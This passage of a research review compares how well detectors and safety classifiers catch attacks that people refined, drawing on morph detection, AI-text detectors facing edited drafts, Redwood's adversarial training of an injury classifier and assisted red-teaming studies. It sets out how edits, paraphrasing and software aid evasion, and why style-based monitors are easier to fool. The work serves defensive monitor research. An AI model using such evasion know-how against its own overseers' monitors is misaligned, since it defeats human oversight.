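| Image texture, using learned filters | 46.5% | 46.2% |
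| 3D shape and reflected light | 52.8% | 52.0% |

Retouching made no practical difference to the best detector. It raised the error of the next three by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. The last two did slightly better on retouched morphs, but they were so close to guessing that this means little. The single-photo detectors were also too weak to be informative, with equal error rates between 32% and 54%.

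The results varied much more with who had done the retouching. The best detector's error ranged from 1.4% to 4.0% across the retouching sources, and Raja and colleagues took such differences as confirmation that careful retouching matters. But the source on which the best detector had its highest error reduced the error of one texture-based detector by 40%. If that source had simply used a more skilled retoucher, its morphs should have been harder for both detectors to catch.

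One of Bologna's public result tables even seems to show that retouching helps the detector. Biometric System Laboratory's *Result of algorithm MagFace 1 on DMAD-SOTAMD_P&S-1.0* covers a two-photo detector that compares features from a face recognition network, tested on printed and scanned morphs. Its equal error rate was 3.97% on manually finished morphs and 6.30% on automatic ones. The table also breaks down the manual results by retouching team. (It names institutions and editing programs, not individual people.)

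| Finishing | Comparisons | Equal error rate | Morph comparisons the detector could not process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 21,790 | 6.30% | 3.59% |
| Manual, all teams | 33,740 | 3.97% | 1.59% |
| Darmstadt, first set | 3,000 | 1.11% | 0% |
| Darmstadt, second set | 7,500 | 2.83% | 0% |
| Norwegian University of Science and Technology | 6,160 | 2.87% | 0% |
| Bologna | 9,580 | 3.65% | 1.04% |
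| Twente | 7,500 | 9.04% | 5.80% |

The detector's error was eight times as high for the Twente team as for the first Darmstadt set. The faces in the morphs explain this better than the retouchers' skill does. The benchmark's photographs came from three sites, and the detector's error was 8.77% on faces from Twente, 3.02% on those from Darmstadt and 1.65% on those from Norway. Raja and colleagues say that the paired faces from Twente were very similar to each other, which made their morphs harder to detect. Twente also used a different border-gate camera, which it had built itself.

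Readers can estimate the share of Twente faces in each group from the last column. The detector processed every comparison involving faces from the other two sites, but failed on 5.49% of those involving Twente faces. If that failure rate was about the same in every group, Twente faces made up about 65% of the automatic comparisons (3.59 divided by 5.49) and only 29% of the manual ones. Together, these shares give almost exactly the number of Twente comparisons in the table.

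If retouching had no effect and the detector's error depended only on where the faces came from, mixing the error rates for the three sites in these proportions would give about 6.5% for automatic morphs and 4.1% for manual ones. The actual rates are close to these, at 6.30% and 3.97%. Equal error rates do not average exactly, so this calculation is rough, but it suggests that retouching had little effect in either direction.

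The same reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the teams. The three sets with no processing failures probably contained no Twente faces. By the same estimate, Twente faces made up about a fifth of Bologna's comparisons and all of the Twente team's, and the error rates rise in that order. Error rates in the first three sets still range from 1.11% to 2.87%, which could reflect the retouchers' skill or the morphing software. The table cannot separate the two, because the results for the second Darmstadt set and the Twente team are identical to those for two particular morphing programs, down to the number of comparisons.

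Other tables from the Biometric System Laboratory add little. One single-photo detector also did better on manual morphs, with an error of 51.17% against 58.30% on automatic ones, but both are worse than guessing. *Result of algorithm Multimodal S-MAD 1 on SMAD-BIOLAB-1.0* lists an error of 40.45% for another detector on a set of 80 morphs. According to the laboratory's *Single-image Morph Attack Detection*, people had retouched every morph in that set, so there are no automatic ones to compare them with.

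### The same morphs before and after retouching

Singh and colleagues introduced a dataset in 2023 that avoids the problem of different faces, because it contains 1,071 morphs both before and after a person retouched them. Each version exists as a digital file, a scan of a high-quality photo print and a scan of an ordinary inkjet print. The researchers trained three single-photo detectors on images of 77 people and tested them on images of 70 others.

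When the detectors were trained and tested on the same type of image, retouched morphs were no harder to detect than the originals. On digital files, all three detectors had error rates below 0.2% with either version. On inkjet prints, all three had lower error rates when trained and tested on retouched morphs than on original ones, in one case 5.7% instead of 10.0%. Singh and colleagues suggest that the retouching may have changed the quality of the images. If so, retouching may remove one kind of trace but leave another.

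Retouched morphs are a harder test for a detector trained only on untouched ones. Singh and colleagues ran this test only together with a change of medium, such as training on digital files and testing on prints. They tested three detectors across six such changes, which gave 18 results for uncompressed images. The error was higher on retouched morphs than on untouched ones in nine cases and lower in the other nine. The largest increase was from 8.5% to 17.3%, and the largest decrease was from 47.1% to 37.3%.

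Changing the medium mattered much more. After training on similar files, the researchers' own detector made no errors on untouched digital morphs. With the same training, its error rate was 31.9% on photo prints and 47.1%, close to guessing, on inkjet prints.

These experiments also offer some evidence on the tuning claim, that monitors miss human-refined attacks because developers tuned them on other kinds. If this were the main cause, training on retouched morphs should make detectors much better at catching them. Across the same 18 combinations, this training reduced the error on retouched morphs by an average of 1.1 percentage points, lowering it in 11 cases and raising it in seven. It also increased the error on untouched morphs by about half a point. Both changes are in the direction the tuning claim predicts, but they are small.

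The result is suggestive at best. All 18 combinations used the same test faces, and the three detectors work in similar ways, so the combinations are far from 18 independent experiments. Equal error rates may also hide larger differences at a strict threshold. Every test involved a change of medium, so the disruption from printing may have masked the effect of retouching. Training a detector on untouched digital morphs and testing it on retouched digital ones would have given a clearer answer.

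The evidence suggests that the detectors failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar, rather than because of human skill. They missed crude morphs made with unfamiliar software and struggled with printed and scanned images, while retouching had small and inconsistent effects. But the retouchers were trying to produce convincing passport photos, not to fool a particular detector, and nothing in these studies suggests that they saw a detector's scores and revised their work in response. Someone with that feedback might do considerably better.

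### Why identity is a better clue than traces

Two-photo detectors generalise better to unfamiliar morphs, but their accuracy depends on which properties of the two photos they compare. All six detectors in the SOTAMD comparison had a trusted photo of the traveller. The one that compared features from a face recognition network had an equal error rate of about 2% on the group of morphs described above, while two of the others did little better than guessing.

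A face recognition network learns to produce similar lists of numbers for different photographs of the same person. The best detector in the comparison runs such a network on the suspect photo and on the picture from the border gate, then subtracts one list from the other. A separate classifier, trained on morphs, decides whether the difference is suspicious. Raja and colleagues attribute the detector's success to the network not having been trained on morphs, so the numbers it produces cannot be tied to the flaws of any particular morphing program. The runner-up subtracts the traveller's face and checks what remains. It has no specific training stage, and the researchers explain its results in a similar way.

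Printing and scanning barely affected the best detector, whose equal error rate on the whole benchmark was 4.54% for digital morphs and 4.62% for printed and scanned ones. Printing and scanning change an image's texture a great deal, but they have to leave the face recognisable for the photo to be usable on a passport.

A morphed passport photo has to look like both people, or one of them can't travel on the passport. The attacker therefore can't edit out the second person's identity. Traces of manipulation are only a side effect of making the morph, so better software, a scanner or a patient retoucher can remove them without making the morph less useful.

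Habits of machine writing are traces in the same sense, so a safety monitor that relies on them should be easier to evade than one that detects the dangerous information in an answer, because the answer would be useless to the attacker without that information. However, a monitor may have no equivalent of the border photo, which officials take themselves, because much of what it reads comes from the person or model it is supposed to check.

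Developers can also make single-photo detectors less dependent on particular programs. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, Marija Ivanovska's team at the University of Ljubljana trained a detector on simulated traces of manipulation instead of actual morphs, which improved its performance on high-quality morphs and previously unseen types. Better test sets would also help. *CITeR High-Quality Morph Datasets*, by Nasrabadi, Dawson and colleagues, describes a shortage of high-quality morphs for training and testing, and a project to produce new sets that will include manually retouched images and be hidden from developers.

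Comparing identities works less well when the two people look alike, because there is less difference to find. In the SOTAMD breakdown, the best detector's error was 6.0% on morphs that two commercial face recognition systems had both accepted as matching both people, and 1.5% on morphs that at least one system had rejected. That difference is far larger than the one between automatic and manual finishing, so choosing which morphs to use mattered more than retouching them. The face recognition systems' scores were enough to make that choice without a person.

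## Detectors of AI-written text and drafts edited by people

AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Developers usually build and test them on passages written entirely by one or the other, so machine drafts edited by people are a less familiar test. In the largest comparison, experts' edits lowered detection more than language models' edits did, though usually not by much. Two other studies found that people's edits reduced detection only a little, while machines' attempts to disguise machine writing reduced it a lot. Training detectors on edited text helps, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from text edited by machines.

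### Classifiers and tests of predictability

Universities, publishers and conference organisers use these detectors to enforce rules about AI use. Some detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine text, while others are statistical tests that need no such training. A language model writes by choosing likely next words, so its text tends to be more predictable to another language model than human writing is. The simplest test averages the probability of each word. Binoculars compares how predictable the text is under two related models, and DetectGPT checks whether small random changes make the text less probable.

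Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, warn that trained classifiers may learn the peculiarities of one dataset or one language model. In some test sets of scientific papers, for example, the human texts kept their original line breaks, while the machine texts had none. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found that changing only the layout of machine-written abstracts reversed 20–27% of one public detector's correct decisions.

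### The same drafts edited by experts and by models

For *Beemo*, Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) collected 2,187 drafts from ten open language models and had experts edit every one. The 25 editors, all native English speakers with experience of improving machine-written text, corrected errors, improved the style and proofread the result. Two stronger models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, also edited each draft under three sets of instructions, producing another 13,122 versions. The researchers then measured how well more than 30 versions of common detectors could tell each kind of text from human answers to the same prompts.

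These are the AUCs of six of the detectors, with human writing as the comparison in every column:

| Detector | Unedited | Edited by experts | Edited by Llama 3.1 | Edited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average word probability (using Qwen2-7B) | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Binoculars | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Likelihood–rank ratio (using Falcon-7B) | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| MAGE, a trained classifier | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
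| DetectGPT (using Qwen2-7B) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AIGC MPU, a trained classifier | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The entropy test, a statistical detector, did no better than roughly chance on any kind of text, and often did worse. Of the other 30 detector versions, 23 had their lowest AUC on the expert-edited drafts. For 20 of those 23, however, that AUC was less than 0.05 below the AUC on drafts edited by whichever model lowered it more. Binoculars was an outlier, with a gap of 0.17.

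The experts' edits impaired detection more than the models' edits did, but neither the amount of editing nor the length of the edited drafts explains the difference. The experts altered about 70% of a draft on average, compared with 60% for GPT-4o and 80% for Llama 3.1. The models cut the drafts to about half their original length, which should have made their versions harder to detect, because detectors are generally less accurate on short texts.

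Two newer detectors show the contrast more clearly. Both estimate how much AI editing a text contains instead of classifying it as human-written or machine-written. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) trained *EditLens* on 60,000 texts, including human writing that language models had edited. On part of the Beemo collection, the experts' edits lowered EditLens's score in 88.9% of documents, by an average of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a language model edited machine drafts from a different collection, the average score fell by only 0.05.

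*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to train a detector that scores each word, and tested it on both kinds of Beemo edit. Further editing by a language model raised the average score by 0.03 to 0.16. Expert editing lowered it by 0.07 or 0.17, depending on whether the training data included fully machine-written texts. The average score stayed the same when people revised human essays, so the detector was not simply reacting to revision. However, expert editing lowered the score in only about two thirds of the Beemo pairs.

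### Where people's edits did less damage

*LLM-as-a-Coauthor* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents MixSet, a collection of 3,600 texts with both human and machine input. Eight people with professional English skills spent 280 hours producing 600 edited versions of machine drafts. They changed individual words in half and whole sentences in the other half to make the prose more natural. For another 600 texts, Llama 2 or GPT-4 altered machine drafts to make them look more human, and people then reviewed and corrected the output. The remaining 2,400 were human texts that a model had revised.

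The table gives the share of each group that detectors flagged as machine-written, before any training on MixSet. The average covers all 12 detectors in the study, and the last two columns show a commercial detector and a trained classifier:

| Text | Average | GPTZero | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 21% | 2% | 31% |
| Unedited machine drafts | 80% | 73% | 86% |
| Drafts with words changed by people | 77% | 72% | 85% |
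| Drafts with sentences changed by people | 72% | 50% | 89% |
| Drafts altered by Llama 2, then reviewed by people | 49% | 72% | 35% |
| Drafts altered by GPT-4, then reviewed by people | 16% | 19% | 4% |

Most detectors caught nearly as many human-edited drafts as unedited ones, but GPTZero's detection rate fell by almost a third when people changed whole sentences. GPT-4's edits lowered detection rates far more, and on average the detectors flagged those drafts less often than genuine human writing. People also reviewed these texts, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the models' output before the review, so it is unknown whether the reviewers made it harder or easier to detect.

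Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Triospect*, also found that machine editing threatens detection more than human editing does. Five annotators edited 250 machine drafts, changing more than half of each. Commercial tools for disguising machine writing, and language models given a similar task, altered about 3,750 more. An existing detector still identified the human-edited drafts with high accuracy, but it often failed on the commercial tools' output. Across all the altered drafts, Binoculars' detection rate fell from 83% to 30% at a false positive rate of 1%. The annotators produced only about 6% of those drafts, so machine editing caused nearly all of the drop.

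The studies disagree partly because their machine editors served different purposes. The models in Beemo were used to make prose cleaner and more natural, while the commercial tools are meant to get text past detectors. The human editors also differed. Beemo's were native English speakers who could rewrite as they saw fit, while those in the *Triospect* study were native Chinese speakers following a fixed scheme for editing English. An editor's aim, skill and freedom may therefore matter more than whether the editor is a person.

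The *Triospect* results also show why Beemo's AUCs can't be converted into detection rates. Binoculars had an AUC of 0.92 on the unaltered drafts and detected 83% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. If its scores had followed bell curves, the same AUC would have meant a detection rate of about 35%. Editing by Beemo's experts may therefore have lowered a detector's detection rate at a strict threshold by much more or much less than the fall in AUC suggests.

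### Training on edited text

The tuning claim suggests that detectors miss edited drafts because their tuning sets contained only pure text. If so, adding edited text should help. Zhang and colleagues came close to testing this directly by training the same detectors with and without mixed texts. They added mixed texts from GPT models and tested the detectors on mixed texts from GPT-4 and Llama 2. On GPT-4's texts, RADAR's AUC rose from 0.73 to 1.00 and GPT-Sentinel's from 0.74 to 0.97. Both classifiers did about as well on Llama 2's texts, so they had not just learned to recognise one model's style. Two other classifiers improved much less on GPT-4's texts, from 0.45 to 0.48 and from 0.64 to 0.70.

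That is good evidence for the tuning claim where machines did the editing. It is weaker evidence where people did, because RADAR was already flagging 85–89% of human-edited drafts before it was trained on all types of mixed text, which left little room to improve detection. After that training, it ranked almost all of those drafts above human writing. When Zhang and colleagues had detectors classify text as human, machine or mixed, RADAR did worst on the drafts that people had edited.

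It is harder to establish how much training on MixSet increases false positives. On purely human and purely machine text, the training lowered F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, by at most about 0.02, and one detector improved. But RADAR's F1 on mixed text was 0.877 for 11 of the 12 types of edit, probably because it caught every edited text and raised the same false alarms each time on one set of human texts. If that set was as large as each set of edited texts, RADAR's false positive rate was about 28%. Another classifier, DistilBERT, scored 0.667 on most types, which is the score for flagging everything on a balanced test.

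RADAR's threshold was probably too lenient. Its AUC was at least 0.98 on each type of edit, so a stricter threshold could have removed most of the false alarms without missing many edited texts. Retraining a detector without resetting its threshold can make it look much worse than it is.

Training can also improve a detector less at a strict threshold than its AUC would suggest. In the *Triospect* study, ImBD, a detector trained on text that language models had rewritten, had an AUC of 0.82 on altered drafts, compared with 0.63 for Binoculars. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, ImBD caught 34% of the altered drafts and Binoculars caught 30%. The two detectors differ in more than their training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it shows that a large gain in AUC can bring only a small gain in detection at the low false positive rates a developer needs.

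Thai and colleagues report better results from training a detector on edited text, though the editors were again machines. Their detector was 94% accurate at separating purely human writing from text with any AI involvement, compared with 81% for the commercial detector Pangram and 69% for Binoculars. The comparison favoured the new detector because the test texts came from the same process as its training texts. Three of the four authors work at the company that develops Pangram. On a harder task with three categories, the new detector's average F1 was 0.90, but it fell to 0.87 on emails, which were not in its training data, and to 0.85 on text from an unfamiliar model.

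None of these studies reports how many human-edited drafts a detector catches at a fixed false positive rate before and after training on such drafts. That comparison would show whether detectors do modestly worse in Beemo because they weren't trained on edited drafts or because editing makes the drafts hard to tell from human writing.

### False alarms on polished human writing

Detectors already flag many human-written texts that AI has only lightly polished, and lowering the threshold to catch more edited drafts would add to this problem. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) used five language models, and no human editors, to polish 300 human texts to different degrees, producing about 14,700 samples. GLTR, a statistical detector, flagged 7% of the untouched texts but 41% of those with extremely minor changes by GPT-4o. Three commercial detectors flagged between 32% and 65%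 of the texts with similarly small changes by Llama 2.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes the same pattern in research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before modern chatbots existed. Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of the versions that a language model had lightly edited. GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited versions. These flags would be correct at a journal that bans all AI assistance, but a journal that allows help with grammar would be accusing honest authors if it relied on them.

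Heavier rewriting can have the opposite effect. Perrone and Romano started with 1,800 human texts and compared detectors at a false positive rate of 1%. Fast-DetectGPT caught 91% of texts that a model had written from scratch, and Binoculars caught 94%. After the same model had rewritten its own work, they caught 78% and 83%. When a model rewrote a person's text, they caught only 31% and 15%. Detectors' results on pure machine text were therefore a poor predictor of their results on texts with human content and machine wording.

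People's edits do not always make writing look more human. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared academic papers before and after professional editing. MAGE's false positive rate fell by 10.7 percentage points after editing, but most detectors based on word statistics became more likely to classify the papers as machine-written. A skilled editor may make prose smoother and more predictable, and those detectors measure predictability.

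### Authorship and danger

Most of the human editors in these studies wanted better prose and were not trying to deceive anyone. Nothing suggests that they saw a detector's scores or revised a draft until it passed, so the results may understate what a determined person could do. But most people edit less skilfully than Beemo's experts. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes an experiment by Baumler and colleagues with 81 participants. Editing moved machine drafts towards each writer's own style, but the edited drafts still resembled the model's writing more than the writer's unassisted work.

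Detectors are not always wrong when they miss an AI draft that a person has edited. Artemova and colleagues' main test counts a draft as machine-written no matter how much the expert changed it, and some editors found it easier to rewrite whole sections than to correct them. If most of the wording is now a person's, "human-written" may be the more useful label. Detectors like *EditLens* measure how much AI editing remains, so their scores are meant to fall after a person edits the text.

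The benchmarks also age quickly. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) points out that models, prompts and editing habits change while a benchmark's texts stay the same. Beemo's drafts came from models with at most 70 billion parameters, such as Llama 2, and its tests included no commercial detectors. Its figures are therefore a poor guide to how today's detectors would handle drafts from today's models.

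The most important difference between these detectors and safety monitors is that they look for signs of AI authorship rather than danger. An editor can remove every trace of machine style from dangerous instructions without making them any safer. Even for detecting authorship, content seems to be a more reliable clue than style. Bao, Rong and colleagues had a language model restate each text in a plain, uniform style, then combined the detector's score for that version with its scores for the original and for a version that kept mainly the style. This raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUC on altered drafts from 0.63 to 0.85, mostly because of the plain version. At a false positive rate of 1%, its detection rate rose from 31% to 44%.

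A safety monitor tuned on machine-written attacks and human-written harmless examples may still react to style. The detector that Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested similarly reacted to line breaks, which have nothing to do with authorship.

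## Software-assisted testers against an injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, paid contractors to try to fool a classifier. The contractors could see the classifier's score as they worked, which the editors and retouchers in the studies above apparently could not. The researchers timed how long the contractors needed to get one harmful passage past the classifier, with and without software that suggested changes. The software cut the time by more than a third, and retraining the classifier on successful attacks roughly doubled the time. The researchers had no working automated attacker to compare with, so the study doesn't measure how much a person adds to software.

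### A filter for stories

A model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which the classifier had to reject if it introduced an injury or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury, including illness and death. The researchers chose a simple task so that people without special training could recognise a failure.

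They also set a very strict threshold, rejecting any sentence that the classifier scored above about 0.2%. This rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences too. A story generator can tolerate that because it can write another sentence, whereas a chatbot with a 25% false positive rate would be unusable. Raters liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones. On 100,033 randomly drawn passages, the first version of the classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 that described injuries, a detection rate of 99.9%.

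To attack the classifier, a contractor wrote or edited a passage on a web page that showed the classifier's current score for it. The software highlighted the words that most affected the score and used a language model to suggest replacements that would lower it. The contractor decided which changes to make and could submit the passage once the score was low enough. Other contractors then checked that the passage still described an injury.

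The researchers collected attacks in three rounds and trained a new classifier after each:

1. Contractors wrote attacks without the software, which added 1,492 passages to the training data.
2. GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased those attacks, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier accepted. This added 12,514 passages.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with the software, which added 4,904.

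Some of the added passages did not describe an injury, because the attempt to lower the score had also removed the injury. Each time passages were added, the researchers took out an equal number of ordinary ones, so a later classifier could not do better merely by having more data.

### Minutes to one failure

In a small experiment, contractors attacked the first and last classifiers both with and without the software. These are the average times they took to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals:

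| Classifier | Without software | With software | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the three rounds | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) | 1.5 times |
| After the three rounds | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) | 1.7 times |

The software may have helped slightly more against the harder classifier, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Judging from the intervals in the table, the true speed-up could plausibly be from 1.2 to 1.9 times before retraining and from 1.1 to 2.5 times after. Retraining had a larger effect than the software did. Contractors with the software took longer to beat the last classifier (26 minutes) than contractors without it took to beat the first (20 minutes).

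A pass-or-fail test would have hidden most of this. If contractors find failures at a constant average rate, the chance of finding at least one in t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the average time per failure. The result of a pass-or-fail test then depends heavily on how long it lasts:

| Average time per failure | Chance of a failure in 10 minutes | In 1 hour | In 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
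| 13 minutes | 54% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 20 minutes | 39% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 26 minutes | 32% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 44 minutes | 20% | 74% | over 99.9% |

Time to failure distinguishes the classifiers, and a developer can convert it into the cost of an attack. A pass-or-fail test would be less useful, because both classifiers would almost certainly fail in eight hours, whether or not the testers had the software, and either could pass a ten-minute test by luck. The random passages didn't distinguish them either, since each of the four versions missed two or three injuries out of 2,447. Time to failure also shows that a detection rate of 99.9% on random cases is a poor guide to how a classifier will perform against an attacker who searches for the exceptions.

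The measure has two weaknesses. The researchers divided the total time by the number of successes, so a contractor who found a trick and reused it would lower the average without finding a new kind of failure. The result also depends on who is attacking, according to the appendix to *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. Most of the contractors' successes only implied an injury, while a researcher with the same software got an unambiguous death past the classifier after about an hour. A developer who cares mainly about serious failures needs to time those separately.

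### Did retraining fix the weakness?

The experiment also bears on the tuning claim, because it tested the effect of training a classifier on human-refined attacks. All four classifiers had the same design, the same amount of training data and similar false positive rates, between 24.5% and 27.8%. In a larger test, contractors used the software against each classifier without knowing which one they faced on a given day. The time per successful attack rose with every version, including the last, which was the only one trained on software-assisted attacks. Adding human-refined attacks to the tuning set therefore seems to have made such attacks harder. Nobody timed new model-generated attacks against the same classifiers, so it is unclear whether the benefit was specific to attacks by people.

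Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where the researchers worked, later added a note to its original announcement calling the tone "overly positive" given the "somewhat weak results". The researchers had wanted a classifier so reliable that nobody could find an injury it missed. But the one they trained still failed on random passages about as often as before, and a determined researcher could still find blatant failures.

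The researchers also suspected that much of the improvement came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. Many contractors had settled on a few simple tactics and used them repeatedly, and the researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting the software-assisted attacks. If they are right, retraining taught the classifier to spot one group's habits, much as morph detectors learned the traces of particular software. The 26 minutes would then apply to people with those habits, and someone who attacked differently might need much less time.

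The researchers did not conclude that the method cannot work. The classifier was small even for 2022, and the instructions encouraged borderline attacks by asking contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text. They thought the software's advantage would probably be larger for blatant failures, which take many more changes to hide, but they did not measure this.

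### Crowdworkers against a live model

Researchers had been paying people to find a model's mistakes for some years, mainly to collect better training data. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) showed online workers a short passage and asked them to write a statement that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A model then classified the statement. Workers saw the model's confidence in each answer and kept trying until the model made a mistake or they ran out of attempts. Other people checked the statements that the model got wrong, and the researchers trained a stronger model for the next round.

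Over three rounds, the share of statements that caused a confirmed mistake fell from 18.3% to 8.1%, then rose to 8.6% when the researchers added new kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.9%. The average time per confirmed mistake on those passages went from 199 seconds in the first round to 355 in the second and 337 in the third. The average number of attempts rose from 3.4 to 6.4 to 7.4, so the workers seem to have tried more often but spent less time on each attempt. The researchers also switched to a better type of model after the first round and doubled the number of attempts allowed, so retraining was not the only cause of the change.

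Those workers had feedback but no assistant. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) gave some workers an assistant. Workers wrote questions about a passage and earned a bonus for each valid question that a question-answering model got wrong. In some versions of the task, a second model suggested questions, which workers could accept, edit or ignore. The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of 20 versions and collected 2,000 valid questions for each.

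| Help for workers trying to fool the model | Time per question | Share of questions that fooled the model | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 seconds | 1.9% | 81 minutes |
| Suggested questions, best version | 63.9 seconds | 6.3% | 21 minutes |
| Suggested questions and answers, best version | 44.2 seconds | 9.5% | 11 minutes |

The best assistant made workers about seven times as fast at finding a failure. Choosing the best of 15 assisted versions exaggerates the benefit somewhat, but even the least effective one reduced the time per success from 81 minutes to 58. Most of the gain came from better questions rather than faster writing. In the best version that offered only suggested questions, workers took slightly longer per question than those without help but were more than three times as likely to succeed.

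This speed-up is much larger than the one Ziegler and colleagues measured, perhaps because the assistant did more of the work. It wrote complete questions, while the injury software only suggested changes to individual words. The best versions also tried each question on the target model first and showed workers the ones it answered worst. Workers may then have mostly checked whether a question was valid and tidied it up. Bartolo and colleagues did not measure how often the suggestions would have succeeded without a worker, so their results can't show how much of the gain depended on human editing.

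### Testers who work with language models

Recent studies use much more capable assistants, but their comparisons are often no more complete. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 university students look for failures in a shopping chatbot. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with AI agents that suggested messages, assessed the chatbot's replies and drafted reports. About half started with the agents, which evens out the effect of practice.

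The average attack success rate, here the share of a student's messages that caused a failure, rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with the agents' help. The students found 11 failures in total without help and 51 with it. If everyone used the full 12 minutes, that is one failure per 77 minutes of work without help and one per 17 minutes with it. Thirty students had a higher success rate with help, six had a lower one, and the other 35 found no failures either way.

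Some of the increase may reflect a change in how students judged attacks. They decided for themselves whether an attack had succeeded, and in the assisted session they first saw the assessment of an agent that flagged 89% of the conversations. They rated the severity of 43% of the assisted attempts as high or critical, compared with 14% of the unassisted ones, and submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which session they came from.

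In the assisted session, messages based on the AI's suggestions succeeded 19.1% of the time, compared with 12.9% for messages that students wrote themselves. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the students' own writing was better. Nearly half of the students used only suggested messages. The study did not test a program that sent the suggestions automatically, which might have done just as well and far faster.

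The students' own messages succeeded more often in the assisted session than in the unassisted one, where the rate was 4.4%. The students may have learned from the suggestions or judged success more generously. Individual students tried an average of 3.3 approaches with help, up from 2.5 without it. As a group, however, they had already covered every approach without help, and six students said the suggestions had anchored their thinking.

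*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) studied automated attacks and people working with AI in separate experiments. Its system has a language model rewrite test prompts from the point of view of a persona, a short description of an imagined person. The automated experiment compared this system with an existing method, RainbowPlus, on six target models. The average attack success rate, as a share of attempts, was 15.3% for RainbowPlus and 22.3% for the persona system when it also generated personas of expert red teamers. Its prompts were also slightly more varied. Because both methods were fully automated, this result shows the value of personas but not of human testers.

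In the second experiment, 11 practitioners who test AI systems in industry spent about 10 minutes rewriting prompts by hand, 10 minutes using an automated method based on fixed categories, and 30 minutes using an interactive version of the persona system. Everyone followed this order, so they had practised for 20 minutes and seen another method's ideas before they used the persona system. They also had three times as long to use it as they had for each of the other methods. Any improvement could have come from the extra practice and time.

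Practitioners who made more edits to the system's prompts had more successes (a correlation of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.94). Those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68, from −0.91 to −0.14). This fits the idea that human refinement makes attacks stronger, but each edit was also another chance to succeed, so persistence alone could produce the same pattern. Deng and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses for larger studies. The practitioners also said that the AI's suggestions led them to ideas they would not have had on their own, even when they did not follow the suggestions closely.

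Only one of these studies reports separate results for people, automation and the two together. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a public site where people try to break the defences of language models. The attack success rate, meaning the share of cases in which a user eventually solved a given challenge, was 47.6% for users who worked by hand, 76.9% for those who used only automation and 63.1% for those who used both.

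These figures can't establish whether adding a person to automation makes it less effective, because users chose their own methods. Someone who tried by hand, got stuck and then wrote a program would count as using both, while those who relied on automation from the start may have been more skilled or have picked different challenges. Automated sessions also averaged 473 attempts, compared with 8 in manual sessions. "Automation" on Crucible included simple scripts that people had written for the purpose, so it is not exactly the same as an AI model attacking by itself.

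| Study | People alone | Machine alone | Together | Main obstacle to comparing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Workers had no assistant |
| Bartolo and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No test of unedited suggestions |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No working automated attacker |
| Mulla and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Users chose their own methods |
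| Park and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No test of suggestions sent automatically |
| Deng and colleagues | Yes | In a separate experiment | Yes | Fixed order and unequal time |

The missing comparison mattered less in 2022, when people were the only serious attackers available and making them faster was clearly useful. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to attack their classifier, but it often produced harmless passages that a classifier wrongly rejected, and its output lacked variety. Automated attackers can now defeat many defences without help; the one at Reflection AI succeeded on 84% of its targets. So even if an assistant makes a person several times as fast, the two together may find failures more slowly than the assistant would alone.

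## Human and automated attackers in jailbreak studies

Since 2024, several studies have compared how well people and automated attackers break language models' defences. People did far better in the early comparisons, but a specially trained AI attacker has since outperformed them. People and automated attackers rarely had the same number of attempts, the same feedback or the same definition of success, and these differences can affect success rates more than the choice of attacker does. The results are therefore weak evidence for the difficulty claim, that monitors miss human-refined attacks more often, and are barely relevant to the team and tuning claims.

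Most of these studies also measure the success of attacks on the model itself rather than a monitor's detection rate. An attack succeeds if the model does something it should have refused to do. Some of the attacks are jailbreaks, and others are prompt injections, which are instructions planted in emails, web pages or files that an AI agent reads during a task.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

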